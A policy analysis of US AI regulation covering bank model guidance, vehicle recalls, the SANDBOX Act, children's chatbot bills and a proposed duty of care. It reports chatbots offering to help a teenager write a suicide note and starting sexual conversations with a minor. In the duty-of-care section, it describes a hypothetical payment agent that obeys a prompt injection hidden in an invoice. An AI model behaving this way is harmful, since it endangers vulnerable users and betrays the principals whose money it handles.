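Three federal agencies supervise banks. The Office of the Comptroller of the Currency (OCC) covers national banks, the Federal Reserve covers bank holding companies and the state banks that join its system, and the Federal Deposit Insurance Corporation (FDIC) covers most other state banks. Their examiners can read a bank's internal records and question its staff, which gives them a much closer view than most regulators get, but they don't approve each model before the bank uses it.

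Banks have used statistical models for decades, for example to estimate whether a borrower will repay. In 2011 the Federal Reserve and the OCC issued guidance, known as SR 11-7, on the losses that a wrong or misused model can cause. On April 17, 2026, the two agencies and the FDIC replaced it. Orrick's *Agencies Overhaul Model Risk Management Guidance for Banks* (2026) lists the other documents they rescinded, including 1997 guidance on examining credit-scoring models and a 2021 statement on models used against money laundering.

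SR 26-2 keeps most of the tasks from the earlier guidance. A bank should still have competent people outside the development team validate a model, and should then monitor it, document it and oversee any vendor that supplied it. Mondaq's *Validating Models Under SR 26-2* describes the main change as making scrutiny proportionate, with more of it for models that drive important decisions. The guidance mainly concerns banks with more than $30 billion in assets.

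The revised guidance on model risk management has little legal force. RegReport's *Banking regulators revise model risk management guidance, rescind previous* (2026) quotes the FDIC as saying that "non-compliance will not result in supervisory criticism." Examiners can still criticize a bank when poor risk management leads to an unsafe or unsound practice or breaks a law, according to KPMG's *Model Risk Management* (2026). The agencies then have strong powers under banking statutes, including the power to order the bank to stop, impose fines and remove executives.

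The April guidance also left out generative AI (models that produce text or images) and agentic AI, on the ground that both are "novel and rapidly evolving," as quoted in American Banker's *Regulators' guidance on model risk leaves many questions unanswered*. Kraus notes that Business Roundtable, a lobby group for large companies, had asked the Federal Reserve to exclude generative AI from the 2011 guidance. The new guidance gave it much the same result. Banks still had a general duty to operate safely, but the most detailed federal advice on models didn't cover the newest ones.

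The OCC partly filled that gap on November 4 with a framework for its examiners, titled "Super Intelligence." National Law Review's *OCC's New AI Supervisory Framework* describes 16 components, covering matters such as what an AI system may access, when a human must approve its decisions, and whether the bank can suspend it and reverse the damage. The framework creates no new requirements. State examiners had received their own playbook in September, with questions, document lists and risk tiers. State agencies supervise about 79 percent of US banks, according to Pape (2026) in *State bank examiners get a playbook for inspecting AI*.

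### Automated driving: recall after sale

The National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA) sets standards for equipment such as brakes and airbags, and carmakers themselves certify that each vehicle meets them. No federal official approves a car before sale, and no federal standard covers how well an automated system drives. A company can put such a system on the road if the vehicle meets the equipment standards and state law allows it.

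The National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA) exercises its main power after vehicles are sold. If a vehicle has a defect that poses an unreasonable safety risk, the manufacturer must notify the agency within five working days of finding it and fix it for free. If the company refuses, NHTSA can investigate and order a recall, and fines can exceed $100 million. Since 2021, the agency has also required companies to report crashes involving automated systems, and reports of serious crashes are now due within five days.

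In December 2023 Tesla recalled about two million cars because its Autopilot system did too little to keep drivers attentive, and sent the cars a software update. Four months later, after crashes in updated cars, NHTSA opened another investigation into whether the fix had worked. In December 2025 Waymo recalled its robotaxi software after vehicles had driven past stopped school buses. Software updates make recalls quick because owners don't have to take their cars to a garage, but NHTSA usually needs crashes or near misses before it can show that a defect exists.

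Some vehicle safety standards assume a human driver. A company that wants to leave out the steering wheel may need an exemption, and the usual exemption covers at most 2,500 vehicles a year. NHTSA announced in September 2025 that it would rewrite several of these standards. The SELF DRIVE Act, which a House subcommittee took up in early 2026, would raise the cap to 90,000 and require companies to prepare a safety case, a documented argument that the system is safe enough to drive. The safety case requirement would add a design rule to a field that has relied on recalls.

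### The House task force and Obernolte's frontier bill

The House Bipartisan Task Force on AI, which Obernolte chaired with Ted Lieu, wanted Congress to build on arrangements like these. Two of the seven principles in its December 2024 report were to keep regulation with the agencies for each sector and to proceed in small steps. Route Fifty's *House AI Task Force recommends sector-specific regs in final report* (2024) reports that Obernolte wanted to regulate outcomes rather than the technology, because the risk of an AI system depends on its context, and wanted Congress to fill gaps that existing agencies don't cover. He thought it would be foolish to pass "one big bill" and consider the job done, and preferred "bite-sized pieces." He and other members opposed universal bureaucracies and licensing regimes.

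Obernolte also said that investors were afraid of the regulatory environment. The task force had heard from companies including OpenAI and Anthropic, and its report pleased the Information Technology and Innovation Foundation, a think tank that generally favors light regulation. The think tank's approval shows that industry could accept the approach, but not that the approach protects people.

Obernolte's later sponsorship of the FRONTIER Act is largely consistent with his task force position. He had always allowed for new law where no agency had authority, and no agency has general authority over frontier models. The bill also stops short of the licensing regime he opposed, because it would have the government license auditors rather than developers.

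State law gave Obernolte another reason. ABA Banking Journal's *Proposed bill seeks to establish federal regulation of AI* (2026) reports that his June draft with Trahan would have displaced state laws on AI models, but not those on how people use AI. If Congress had blocked the state rules on models without replacing them, frontier developers would have faced hardly any model-level rules. A federal audit requirement makes losing the state rules easier for Democrats to accept. Obernolte still leaves most uses of AI to sector agencies and states, but he no longer treats sector rules as enough for the most capable models.

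The White House has stayed closer to the task force's position. In March 2026, it urged Congress to rely on existing agencies with subject expertise rather than create a new AI regulator, according to *White House Pushes Congress to Override State AI Laws* (Reyner, 2026). The White House also recommended regulatory sandboxes, in which companies try out products under relaxed rules.

### The SANDBOX Act

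Ted Cruz had already introduced a bill to create one. His SANDBOX Act, of September 10, 2025, would let a company ask for a temporary waiver of federal regulations that stand in the way of an AI product. The White House Office of Science and Technology Policy (OSTP) would run the program. U.S. Congress' *SANDBOX Act* (2025) and the unofficial copy in AGORA's *S 2750 SANDBOX Act 2025* (2025) set out the procedure:

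1. The company names the rules it wants waived, the risks it foresees and how it would reduce them.
2. OSTP sends the application within 14 days to each agency that enforces those rules.
3. The agency has 90 days to approve or deny it, with one possible extension of 30 days. If the agency misses the deadline, OSTP presumes that it doesn't object and may proceed.
4. If the agency refuses, the company can appeal to OSTP, which can approve the waiver itself.
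5. The company signs an agreement on safeguards with OSTP and the agency head, and must report any harmful incident within 72 hours.

A waiver would last two years, and OSTP could renew it four times, for a total of ten years. OSTP would have to grant a renewal unless circumstances had materially changed or the company had failed to correct a breach of the agreement. Each year OSTP would send Congress a list of rules to repeal or amend, and Congress could vote on them by simple majority without a Senate filibuster.

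Cruz presented the bill on the day he introduced it, at a Commerce subcommittee hearing with OSTP's director, Michael Kratsios. According to the transcript, Senate Commerce Committee's *AI’ve Got a Plan* (2026), Cruz said that the sandbox "is not a free pass" and that AI companies would follow the same laws as everyone else. They would still be subject to statutes and ordinary lawsuits for damages, which the bill leaves alone, but not to the waived regulation. A company with a waiver could use AI to do something that the government would punish a competitor for doing without AI.

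Kratsios cited a drone pilot program from Trump's first term, which he said had produced the data the Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) needed for a new rule on flying drones beyond the operator's sight. The example supports supervised trials, although the rule was only a proposal at the time. It is weaker support for Cruz's SANDBOX Act, because the FAA decided which flights to allow, whereas under the bill OSTP could overrule the agency with expertise in the hazard.

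Supporters make a good point about old rules, which can block a vehicle without making anyone safer if they assume a human operator. The Foundation for American Innovation, a think tank, told OSTP that transportation rules often make this assumption, Kraus reports. Kraus also cites a survey, commissioned by a trade association, in which 59 percent of small European technology firms developing AI said regulation had delayed their products, compared with 44 percent of American ones. The firms' answers don't show whether the delays prevented harm.

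Critics object most to OSTP's power. Public Citizen's *SANDBOX Act Puts Public Safety on the Chopping Block* calls the authority to override agencies unprecedented and warns that companies would treat Americans as test subjects. OSTP could itself apply to waive a rule and, if the agency refused, decide its own appeal. In *The Rise of OIRA 2.0*, Goodwin warns that a White House office could give individual businesses exemptions as political favors. The bill would require OSTP to publish its criteria and report each waiver to Congress, which would help expose favoritism but wouldn't prevent it.

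If an agency did not respond by the deadline, OSTP would still have to choose to proceed and the company would need a signed agreement, so Public Citizen overstates the effect of agency silence when it says a waiver would be automatic. But the deadline would favor applicants whenever an agency was short of staff.

The bill's definitions deserve more criticism than they have received because they may exclude some financial harms. An application must address health and safety risks, unfair or deceptive practices, and "risk of economic damage," which the bill defines as tangible, physical harm to a consumer's property or assets. A lending model that wrongly denies people loans harms them financially but damages nothing physical. Unless the agency could call the practice unfair or deceptive, that harm might not fit any of the three categories.

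The bill would also affect the three fields unevenly:

- **Cars:** vehicle standards are regulations, so a waiver could have a large effect.
- **Medicine:** the duty to seek FDA clearance is in the statute, which the bill can't waive, so a device maker could escape some of the FDA's detailed requirements but not the duty itself.
- **Lending:** the Chamber of Commerce wants relief from having to explain credit denials, but the Equal Credit Opportunity Act itself requires specific reasons, so waiving the regulation wouldn't remove the duty.

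Opposition to the SANDBOX Act has continued. In September 2026 the Center for American Progress' *The SANDBOX Act Uses AI Policy as a Trojan Horse* called it a mechanism for broad federal deregulation. El Observador's *CA advocates fight for more oversight of AI* (2026) reports that 64 civil rights, consumer and technology groups signed a letter against a similar waiver bill for financial firms. The SANDBOX Act lapses on January 3 unless Congress enacts it first. Cruz also loses his committee chairmanship to a Democrat that day.

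### A hospital triage tool after a model update

Suppose a hospital's emergency department uses an AI tool to help nurses decide which patients to see first. A small company makes the tool using a general model it rents from a large developer. The developer updates the model to make its answers shorter. The tool then begins to rate sudden, severe headaches as low priority. A patient with a brain hemorrhage waits four hours and dies.

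The Centers for Medicare and Medicaid Services (CMS) can investigate the hospital, because hospitals must meet its safety conditions to receive Medicare money. Federal law also requires emergency departments to screen every patient for an emergency condition, and triage doesn't count as that screening. CMS can demand a correction plan and eventually cut off payment. The state health department can act against the hospital's license. Neither agency approves the software, and an order to this hospital doesn't protect patients at other hospitals.

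The FDA's authority over the tool's maker depends on whether the tool is a device. The maker might argue that the tool only advises nurses, who can read its reasons and disagree. The FDA could answer that a nurse with a full waiting room has no time to check those reasons and will rely on the rating. If the FDA is right, the maker needed clearance, and it must control its suppliers and report the death. It might also have needed new clearance for the update, unless its change plan covered it. The FDA could then order a recall covering every hospital with the tool. If the maker is right, the FDA has no authority over the tool, but the Federal Trade Commission (FTC) could still act if the maker had made false claims about the tool's accuracy.

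The device rules depend on the maker knowing when its product changes, and this maker may not have known. It could have tied its tool to one dated version of the model, but developers retire old versions, so it would eventually have had to switch to a newer one. Its best protection is a contract requiring notice of updates, which a small customer may lack the bargaining power to get.

The model's developer sold a general text model and never offered it for medical use, so the FDA would have difficulty treating the model as a device. The statute's definition of a device includes components, but the FDA's quality rules exempt companies that make only components, and after *Loper Bright* a court would not have to accept a broader reading by the agency. The FTC can punish unfair or deceptive conduct, but it has no rule on testing model updates. CAISI can test the model only if the developer agrees.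 The patient's family could sue under state law, but no federal health regulator clearly has the authority to order the developer to undo the update or warn other toolmakers.

The FRONTIER Act wouldn't fill this gap either, because it covers single incidents that cause more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or over $1 billion in damage. A fault that killed one patient at each of 60 hospitals over a month might never count as one incident. Congress could better fill the gap with a narrower rule that requires developers to notify customers in safety-critical fields of model changes and to keep the old version available long enough for them to test the new one.

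### Gaps, duplication and staffing

The hospital case supports the objection that sector regulation leaves gaps, but some gaps fall within one field while others span several. Congress could amend the Cures Act to settle whether the triage tool is a medical device. The lack of a driving test for automated cars is also confined to one field. The developer is harder to regulate this way, since a single update could affect hospitals, banks and carmakers at once, and Congress would have to amend several statutes to reach one company.

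Banking law offers a partial precedent. The Bank Service Company Act lets federal supervisors examine companies that perform certain services for banks, as if the banks were doing the work themselves. It is debatable whether access to a general-purpose AI model counts as such a service. But the law shows that Congress can extend a sector agency's authority to the sector's suppliers without creating an AI regulator, and Congress could give health regulators a similar power.

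That would add to the second problem, duplication. A company that sells the same AI agent to national and state banks may already have to answer questions under both the OCC's framework and the state playbook. If each sector agency also examined the underlying model, its developer would have to answer many of the same questions for each one. Some repetition is useful, because even a good general test can't show whether nurses override the tool when they should. Repeating tests of whether the model's files could be stolen or whether it has dangerous biological knowledge would add much less, and one agency could run those tests for all the others.

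Staffing is a problem for any approach, but sector regulation needs AI expertise in many agencies at once. In February 2025, the FDA dismissed device reviewers, including some who worked on AI, and soon asked some of them to return. In March, the Department of Health and Human Services announced that it would cut about 3,500 FDA jobs but would spare product reviewers. The Financial Times reported in the same period that NHTSA had lost several people from its small office for vehicle automation. At the Kratsios hearing, Senator Tammy Baldwin objected that the administration had canceled over $800 million in National Science Foundation grants and $8.9 billion in medical research grants. Those cuts fell on researchers rather than regulators, so they bear more on agencies' future supply of experts than on current enforcement.

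Staff shortages weaken the claim that existing agencies are ready to take on AI with their current employees, but they don't by themselves favor creating a new AI agency, which would have to hire from the same pool. The shortages would matter more under the SANDBOX Act, because an agency with too few reviewers to answer a company's waiver request within 90 days could lose its say over whether the company had to follow its rules.

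## Design rules for chatbots that children use

No sector agency approves the chatbots that children use for advice or companionship. The FTC can punish a company that deceives its users, and a 1998 privacy law limits what personal information online services may collect from children under 13. But no federal statute sets design rules for chatbots built for 14-year-olds. Senators from both parties have proposed such rules.

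### What parents told the Senate

On September 16, 2025, three parents testified before a Senate Judiciary subcommittee chaired by Josh Hawley, a Missouri Republican. Megan Garcia's son, Sewell Setzer III, died by suicide at 14 after a long relationship with a chatbot on Character.AI, a service where users create and talk to AI characters. Matthew Raine's son Adam died at 16 after confiding in OpenAI's ChatGPT. A Texas mother, testifying as Jane Doe, said her autistic son began harming himself after using Character.AI.

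Chat logs are the strongest evidence in such cases because they show what a product did to a child, which a company can't dismiss as speculation about future technology. NPR's *How Google is drafting AI chatbot laws around the country* (2026) reports that ChatGPT offered to help write Adam Raine's suicide note. It also describes Juliana Montoya, a 13-year-old from Colorado who died in 2023. Police examined her phone and found that Character.AI chatbots had started sexual conversations she hadn't invited.

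NPR counted at least 75 lawsuits over alleged chatbot harms, many involving children, but a complaint is one side's account and so is limited evidence that a chatbot caused a death. OpenAI responded to the Raine family's lawsuit by saying that ChatGPT had urged Adam Raine more than 100 times to seek help and that he had evaded its safeguards. Character.AI settled with several families in January 2026, including Garcia's and Montoya's, so no jury decided what had caused those deaths.

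Counting cases can't settle the question either. Robbie Torney of Common Sense Media, a children's advocacy group, told the subcommittee that 72 percent of teenagers in one survey had tried an AI companion. More than 2,000 American teenagers die by suicide in a typical year. If most teenagers have tried a companion, many of those who die will have used one even if companions have no effect on suicide. Researchers would need to compare similar teenagers who do and don't use companions. The CHATBOT Act, one of the bills below, would require a federal study of how chatbots affect children's relationships and mental health.

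The evidence supports some rules better than others. A company doesn't need a causal study to know that its chatbot shouldn't offer to write a child's suicide note. But barring all teenagers from sympathetic chatbots depends on the broader claim that these products do more harm than good to minors in general, which the testimony doesn't establish.

### The GUARD Act and the CHATBOT Act

Hawley and Richard Blumenthal, a Connecticut Democrat, introduced the GUARD Act six weeks after the hearing. Ted Cruz and Brian Schatz, a Hawaii Democrat, introduced the CHATBOT Act in April 2026. The GUARD Act bans a type of product for minors, while the CHATBOT Act gives parents control over it.

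| | GUARD Act (May 2026 text) | CHATBOT Act (April 2026 text) |
|---|---|---|
| **Companies covered** | Anyone offering consumers a general chatbot | Services whose primary function is a general chatbot |
| **Rule for minors** | No AI companions under 18 | Family account under 13; parental consent from 13 to 17 |
| **Age check** | Mandatory for all companion users | Not mandatory |
| **Main design duties** | Say it is AI when each conversation starts; never pose as a human or licensed professional | Parental controls, with the most protective settings as the default |
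| **Penalty** | Up to $250,000 per violation | FTC penalties; state suits for damages |
| **Committee vote** | 22 to 0, April 30, 2026 | Voice vote, August 5, 2026 |

The US Senate's *GUARD Act* (2026) contains both the original bill and the version that replaced it in committee. The original would have required every chatbot user to prove their age and every chatbot to remind users every 30 minutes that it was not human. The replacement drops the reminder and limits age checks to AI companions, but raises the maximum penalty above $100,000.

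The bill's reach now depends largely on what counts as a companion. The chatbot must simulate a sustained relationship or emotional interaction with the user. It must also show lasting affection, handle the user's emotional disclosures, or have a persistent character that presents itself as sentient, fictional or social. A Character.AI persona plainly qualifies. A general assistant that remembers a teenager's troubles and responds with sympathy might qualify too. A company in doubt would have good reason to check every user's age, because the bill counts each violation separately. If a court treated each of 10,000 minors as one violation, the maximum penalty would be $2.5 billion.

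The GUARD Act would create two criminal offenses that apply to all general chatbots, not only companions. A company would commit the first if it offered a chatbot that it knew engaged minors in sexually explicit conduct, or if it recklessly ignored that fact. The second covers chatbots that solicit, induce or coerce minors to commit suicide, self-harm or violence. The US attorney general could also sue over the age-check, disclosure and companion rules, and state attorneys general could ask a court to stop violations. Hawley has pressed Senate leader John Thune for a floor vote, according to Fox News' *Hawley champions GUARD Act as heartbroken families say AI chatbots allegedly pushed*.

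Under the US Senate's *CHATBOT Act* (2026), a parent with a family account could limit the child's time, turn off rewards and notifications, block purchases, and read a full record of the conversations. Parents could also decide how long the chatbot remembers what their child tells it. The memory control has a technical rationale, since OpenAI acknowledged in August 2025 that its safeguards can become less reliable in long conversations. The bill would have government auditors study how many messages it takes for a chatbot to depart from its intended behavior.

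The April text has two weaknesses. It covers only services that provide a chatbot as their "primary function," which may leave out chatbots built into social networks such as Instagram, which teenagers already use. It also fixes a teenager's settings at the most protective level if the parent consents to an account but doesn't create a family account. For a time limit, that level is arguably zero minutes, so the FTC or a court would have to set a sensible limit.

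The April text also included little about what a chatbot should do when a child talks about suicide, which the committee addressed in August. As Cruz explained in the Senate Commerce Committee's *Commerce Committee Advances Kids Online Safety Legislation*, companies would have to make reasonable efforts to keep chatbots from showing minors obscene material or facilitating suicidal thoughts. They would also refer suicidal children to crisis services and, if the child had a family account, alert the parents. These measures respond to the chat logs more directly than the parental controls do, since many parents will never open the settings.

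### Blackburn's draft and the other chatbot bills

Marsha Blackburn, a Tennessee Republican who also cosponsored the GUARD Act, included chatbot rules in a much broader discussion draft in 2026. The rules combined age checks, a disclosure every 30 minutes and a ban on certain design features. The disclosure matched the one that the GUARD Act's sponsors later dropped. Repeating a disclosure may do little good, since Character.AI already displayed a notice that everything its characters say is made up, and the parents complained that their children formed attachments anyway. Banning a feature is a stronger measure, but it takes away the choice that the CHATBOT Act would give parents. The draft also contained a wider duty of care for AI developers.

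The House voted 266 to 117 to pass the KIDS Act, which includes a lighter rule called the SAFE BOTs Act. According to Steptoe's summary, it would require chatbots to tell minors that they are AI and that they do not give advice from a licensed professional.

Another Senate bill, the Youth AI Privacy Act from Massachusetts Democrat Ed Markey, would limit how long a chatbot can keep a minor's personal information. The default limit would be 30 days, though parents could extend it, according to Broadband Breakfast's *Senate Commerce Advances Kids’ Online Safety Bills* (2026). Markey said the limit would prevent "a permanent memory for minors." The Commerce Committee approved the bill on the same day as the CHATBOT Act, after removing families' right to sue from the bill, as EPIC's *Senate Commerce Committee Advances Youth AI Privacy Act* (2026) notes.

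### When a design rule becomes a speech rule

The First Amendment protects online speech, and minors have speech rights too. If a law singles out speech for its subject or message, judges usually uphold it only when the government proves that it is narrowly tailored to a compelling interest. A law that applies regardless of subject or message faces an easier test. A rule on chatbot design is therefore most likely to survive a First Amendment challenge when a company can follow it without considering what the chatbot says.

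Markey's memory limit fits that description, as does a limit on notifications, since both work the same way whatever a child discusses. The GUARD Act's ban on companions is harder to defend, because companies must judge whether a chatbot's responses suggest affection or whether a character claims to be sentient. Two chatbots could run on the same software, and only the warmer one would be illegal to offer to a 17-year-old. ITIF's *The GUARD Act Fails to Guard Kids’ Best Interests on AI Companions* (2026) argues that the bill tramples free speech and that companions can help minors as tutors, coaches or therapists.

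Supporters can reply that a simulated relationship is a product behavior and that a machine has no speech rights. In May 2025 the federal judge in Garcia's lawsuit declined to hold, at that early stage, that Character.AI's output was speech. But she let the company invoke its users' right to receive speech, which could defeat a law even if chatbots have no rights of their own. The settlement ended the case before an appeals court could rule.

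Courts have blocked many state child-safety laws, though not all of them:

- In *Brown v. Entertainment Merchants Association* (2011), the Supreme Court struck down California's ban on selling violent video games to minors. The majority also doubted that a state could require parental consent for speech that minors have a right to hear.
- In 2025, federal judges struck down an Arkansas law on age checks and parental consent for social media and an Ohio law on parental consent.
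- In 2024, a federal appeals court kept a block on California's requirement that companies assess and reduce the risk of children seeing harmful content. A year later the same court let most of the state's limits on addictive feeds stand, but blocked its rule on showing "like" counts.
- In *Free Speech Coalition v. Paxton* (2025), the Supreme Court upheld a Texas law requiring pornography sites to check ages.

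The Texas decision supports age checks for sexual chatbots much better than for sympathetic ones. The state could burden adults somewhat to keep minors away from the sexual material covered by that law because minors have no right to see it. Most conversations with a companion chatbot contain no such material. The *Brown* decision is also a problem for the CHATBOT Act, which would make a 17-year-old get permission before opening an account, even to ask about history or politics.

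Drafters have tried to anticipate court challenges. Committee staff told Axios they wanted the CHATBOT Act to survive in court and expected to revise it after AI companies had seen it (*Congress ramps up bipartisan AI efforts*). The bill leaves most choices to parents and doesn't require age checks. The new version of the GUARD Act adds a clause that would preserve the rest of the law if a court struck down one part.

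Its wording on suicide also became narrower. The original covered chatbots that encourage or promote suicide, while the replacement covers those that solicit, induce or coerce minors to commit it. In 2014, Minnesota's supreme court struck down a state ban on encouraging or advising suicide but upheld the ban on assisting it. The new wording is less likely to cover a novel or a general discussion of suicide, though the meaning of "induce" is still open to dispute.

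### Age checks and privacy

To keep minors away from companions, a company has to determine which users are adults. The GUARD Act would freeze every existing companion account on the day the law took effect until the user proved they were an adult, and companies would have to repeat the check periodically. EFF, a digital-rights group, warned that the bill could make countless companies collect sensitive identity data. That objection best fits the original version of the bill, which was broader. The industry group NetChoice said in Roll Call that such data would become "honeypots ripe for cybercriminals."

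In October 2025 the chat service Discord disclosed that hackers may have obtained images of about 70,000 users' identity documents from a contractor. Users had submitted them to appeal decisions about their age. A similar breach could do more harm to users of companion chatbots, because a stolen record could connect someone's legal name to conversations about illness, sex or an unhappy marriage. Some adults would stop using the service rather than take that risk, so the privacy objection is also a speech objection.

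The GUARD Act would restrict how companies handle age-verification data. They could collect only what they need, would have to encrypt it in transit, and could not sell or share it. They would also have to delete it once they no longer needed it to verify age or "maintain compliance," but the second condition gives a cautious company a reason to keep records in case the government asks for proof.

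A better option among the permitted methods is to rely on age information already linked to a bank card, app store or phone account, so the chatbot provider might never see an identity document. Ideally, the phone would confirm only that its user was an adult. The Senate's Kids Online Safety Act would order a study of whether such checks are feasible, according to Biometric Update's *45 attorneys general back KOSA as age verification question remains open*. Such checks would reduce the number of companies holding documents, but would give Apple and Google more control over who can use a chatbot. They would also fail on a tablet that a parent shares with a child.

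A New York law that Governor Kathy Hochul signed in October 2026 instead makes companies block risky chatbot features, such as those that build emotional dependency, for minors and for anyone whose age they haven't verified. Scary Mommy's *New York’s New AI Law Prohibits Bots From Dangerous Behaviors With Minors* (2026) reports that companies must delete the age information after the check. An adult who refused to prove their age would presumably lose only those features, rather than have their account frozen.

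The CHATBOT Act doesn't require age checks, because it applies only when a company knows that a user is a minor. But a company also counts as knowing if a reasonable person would have realized it from the circumstances, such as a user who keeps mentioning eighth grade. The Congressional Research Service, which advises Congress, found that some companies might adopt age checks under two other children's bills that don't require them, as Biometric Update's *KOSA stalls in Senate as age assurance moves into online safety debate* reports. The CHATBOT Act creates the same incentive. Reason Foundation's *The Senate’s CHATBOT Act could undermine privacy and free speech* predicts that chatbot services would have to collect more sensitive data. The bill doesn't require this, but some companies would probably do it to protect themselves.

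The bill also creates a privacy problem within families. A parent who opens a family account for a 17-year-old can read every conversation, including one about abuse at home. Ambrose (2026) nevertheless prefers parental controls and targeted safeguards to age verification and blanket bans in *How Policymakers Should (and Shouldn’t) Address Chatbot Safety for Children*. Controls over time, purchases and notifications would give parents much of what they need without letting them read the conversations, and an alert could cover the most urgent exception, a suicidal crisis.

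### Why chatbot bills moved faster

Hawley and Blumenthal introduced a bill on testing advanced AI in September 2025, a month before the GUARD Act, but the chatbot bills advanced faster. The GUARD Act won a unanimous committee vote within about six months, and new bipartisan pairs kept introducing chatbot bills. Republican John Curtis and Democrat Adam Schiff introduced one in June 2026, as Ripon Advance's *Bipartisan bill to protect children from AI chatbot harm sponsored by Curtis* (2026) reports. Democrat Andy Kim and Republican Jon Husted introduced another in July.

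Senators most likely voted yes because the victims were already known. Bereaved parents stood with Hawley when he introduced the GUARD Act and, according to his office's *Senator Hawley's GUARD Act to Protect Kids from AI Chatbots Passes Committee* (2026), watched the committee vote. A senator could support the bill without accepting any forecast about superintelligence. ArcaMax also connects the CHATBOT Act's release to parents' testimony and to rising concern about AI before the midterms. None of this proves why each senator voted yes, but industry consent is a poor explanation, because Hawley complained of heavy last-minute lobbying against his bill and a trade group whose members include Google, Meta and Amazon opposed the CHATBOT Act.

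Quick committee action hasn't produced a law. On September 16, 2026, Kentucky Republican Rand Paul blocked a request for unanimous consent to advance a bill requiring an emergency off switch in advanced AI. He warned that the mandate was so broad it could cover search engines and medical software, according to News' *US Senate blocks AI ‘kill switch’ bill amid debate over superintelligence risks* (2026). Two weeks later he blocked the Kids Online Safety Act in the same way, despite its 75 cosponsors, arguing that it would push platforms to remove lawful speech.

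## A legal duty to design against foreseeable harm

The Kids Online Safety Act, which Paul blocked, would put a duty of care on online platforms, meaning a legal obligation to take reasonable steps to prevent foreseeable harm. Most chatbot bills specify which features companies must build or leave out. A duty of care leaves those choices to the company and lets a court or agency judge whether they were good enough. Several senators want to impose a duty of care on AI developers. It would cover dangers that legislators did not think to list in the statute, but developers would be less sure what the law required.

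### Negligence, defective design and supervision

Suppose a company sells an AI agent that pays other businesses' bills. A thief hides an instruction in an invoice, and the agent sends the thief $200,000 because it treats the instruction as if the customer had written it. Security researchers have warned about this trick, called prompt injection, since 2022.

In a negligence case, the customer would have to show that the company owed it a duty of care, failed to take reasonable care, and caused the loss through that failure. Much would depend on whether the company had tested the agent with hostile invoices and what it did about the results. If the company took reasonable care, it would not be liable for the loss.

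In a product liability case about design, the court would judge the agent itself. In many states the customer would have to show that a safer design was feasible, such as one that asked a person to approve any payment to a new recipient. The company's efforts would be no defense if the agent was defective. The two tests often give the same answer, because courts usually decide whether the safer design was reasonable by comparing its costs and benefits. But the customer wouldn't need to prove who at the company knew what.

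Courts also haven't settled whether product liability covers software. They developed it for physical goods and have often treated software as a service or as information. In May 2025, the judge in Megan Garcia's lawsuit against Character.AI let product liability claims proceed where they concerned the app's design rather than the ideas its characters expressed. Most courts also don't allow product liability claims for purely financial losses, so the customer in this example might have to rely on its contract.

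A regulator that enforced a duty of care could demand the company's test results and order a fix before any theft. A similar duty in federal workplace law has, since 1970, required employers to keep workplaces free of recognized hazards that are likely to cause death or serious injury, even if no specific rule covers the hazard. In 2014 a federal appeals court upheld its use against SeaWorld after a killer whale killed a trainer, although no regulation covered work with whales. Fines under such a duty go to the government, so injured people still have to sue for compensation.

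### The Thune, Cruz and Klobuchar talks

In September 2026, Thune, Cruz and Klobuchar discussed a government-enforced duty for developers of the most advanced models to design them with the goal of preventing catastrophic risks, Senate aides told Reuters. Cruz wrote publicly of biological and nuclear threats. Klobuchar wanted developers to work with government experts who would verify and test their models. An aide and a lobbyist told Reuters a few days later that the commerce secretary could demand evidence that a company was taking reasonable steps and send government auditors to test its products. The senators also discussed overriding some state laws and letting the government block unsafe releases.

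Reuters could not determine what would count as "reasonable." *Senate AI bill would let Washington block unsafe models* (Stan, 2026) reports that the main fight was over who would run the safety tests. If a developer could prove reasonable care with its own tests, it would largely decide what "reasonable" meant, whereas government tests would give that power to officials. In a letter published by the advocacy group Americans for Responsible Innovation (ARI, 2026), a coalition that included Consumer Reports and Common Sense Media urged senators to have the government, not AI companies, set binding standards.

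Thune said in Reuters' *US senators weigh requiring AI giants to commit to preventing catastrophe* (2026) that Congress could put guardrails around the most serious threats without hurting America's position in the AI race. But the negotiators already disagreed about how far to go, according to Gold's *Disagreements reemerge in bipartisan AI safety talks* (2026). Cruz had also canceled a markup planned for the summer, saying he wanted to focus on child safety.

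Everett and Gold (2026) reported in *Bipartisan AI safety talks stall out in Senate* that the talks had stalled by September 29. Cruz told them that the parties had not agreed on the bill and that any markup would have to wait until after the election. AP's December 4 list of leading proposals did not include a duty of care.

The negotiators' positions have also changed. Maria Cantwell, the Commerce Committee's top Democrat, released her own framework for catastrophic risks in October, according to Law360's *House, Senate Dems Pitch Plans To Clamp Down On AI Harms*. Her party takes over the committee in January, so a new bill is more likely to start from her framework than from the unfinished one.

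### What "reasonable" would mean

Learned Hand, a federal appeals judge, proposed a test for reasonable care in a 1947 case about a runaway barge. Leaving out a precaution is unreasonable if the precaution costs less than the harm it can be expected to prevent. If *B* is its cost, *L* is the size of the harm, and *p*₀ and *p*₁ are the chances of that harm without and with the precaution, the omission is unreasonable when:

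*B* < (*p*₀ − *p*₁) × *L*

Suppose a $40 million safeguard would cut the chance of a $1 billion harm from 6 percent to 1 percent. The expected saving is 5 percent of $1 billion, or $50 million, so leaving out the safeguard is unreasonable. If the safeguard would cut the chance by only one percentage point, the expected saving is $10 million and the company may reasonably leave it out. The safeguard breaks even at a cut of four percentage points, where the expected saving is $40 million. Juries seldom do this arithmetic, because judges usually just tell them to ask what a reasonably careful person would have done, but it shows what they have to weigh.

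Critics say that a duty of care is too vague for AI because nobody knows these probabilities. Insurers can estimate the risk of a car crash from past crashes, but there is no such record for AI-assisted pandemics. The critics are right about the $40 million safeguard. One honest expert might estimate that it cuts the probability of harm by two percentage points and another might say seven, and the developer couldn't know which one a jury would believe.

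The objection is much weaker for cheap safeguards. If the safeguard cost $1 million, it would be worth using if it reduced the risk by more than a tenth of a percentage point, and both experts would agree that the developer should have used it. A duty of care therefore works fairly well for deciding whether a developer should have fixed a known security hole, but poorly for deciding whether it should have delayed a model for six months.

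When the estimates are evenly balanced, the result depends on who has the burden of proof. In a lawsuit, the injured person must show that the developer was probably unreasonable, so the developer would win. The September proposal would have required developers to produce evidence that their steps were reasonable, and the government might have won. Congress could remove a good deal of uncertainty by specifying who has the burden of proof, even if it never defined "reasonable."

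Supporters reply that technical standards and court decisions gradually fill in the details. In 2023 the National Institute of Standards and Technology published a voluntary framework for managing AI risks. If a developer departed from that framework, or from its competitors' normal practice, a court could treat this as evidence of carelessness. But following normal practice is not a complete defense. In 1932 Judge Learned Hand held the owners of two tugboats responsible for barges lost in a storm because the tugs had no working radios to receive weather reports, although few tug companies supplied them at the time.

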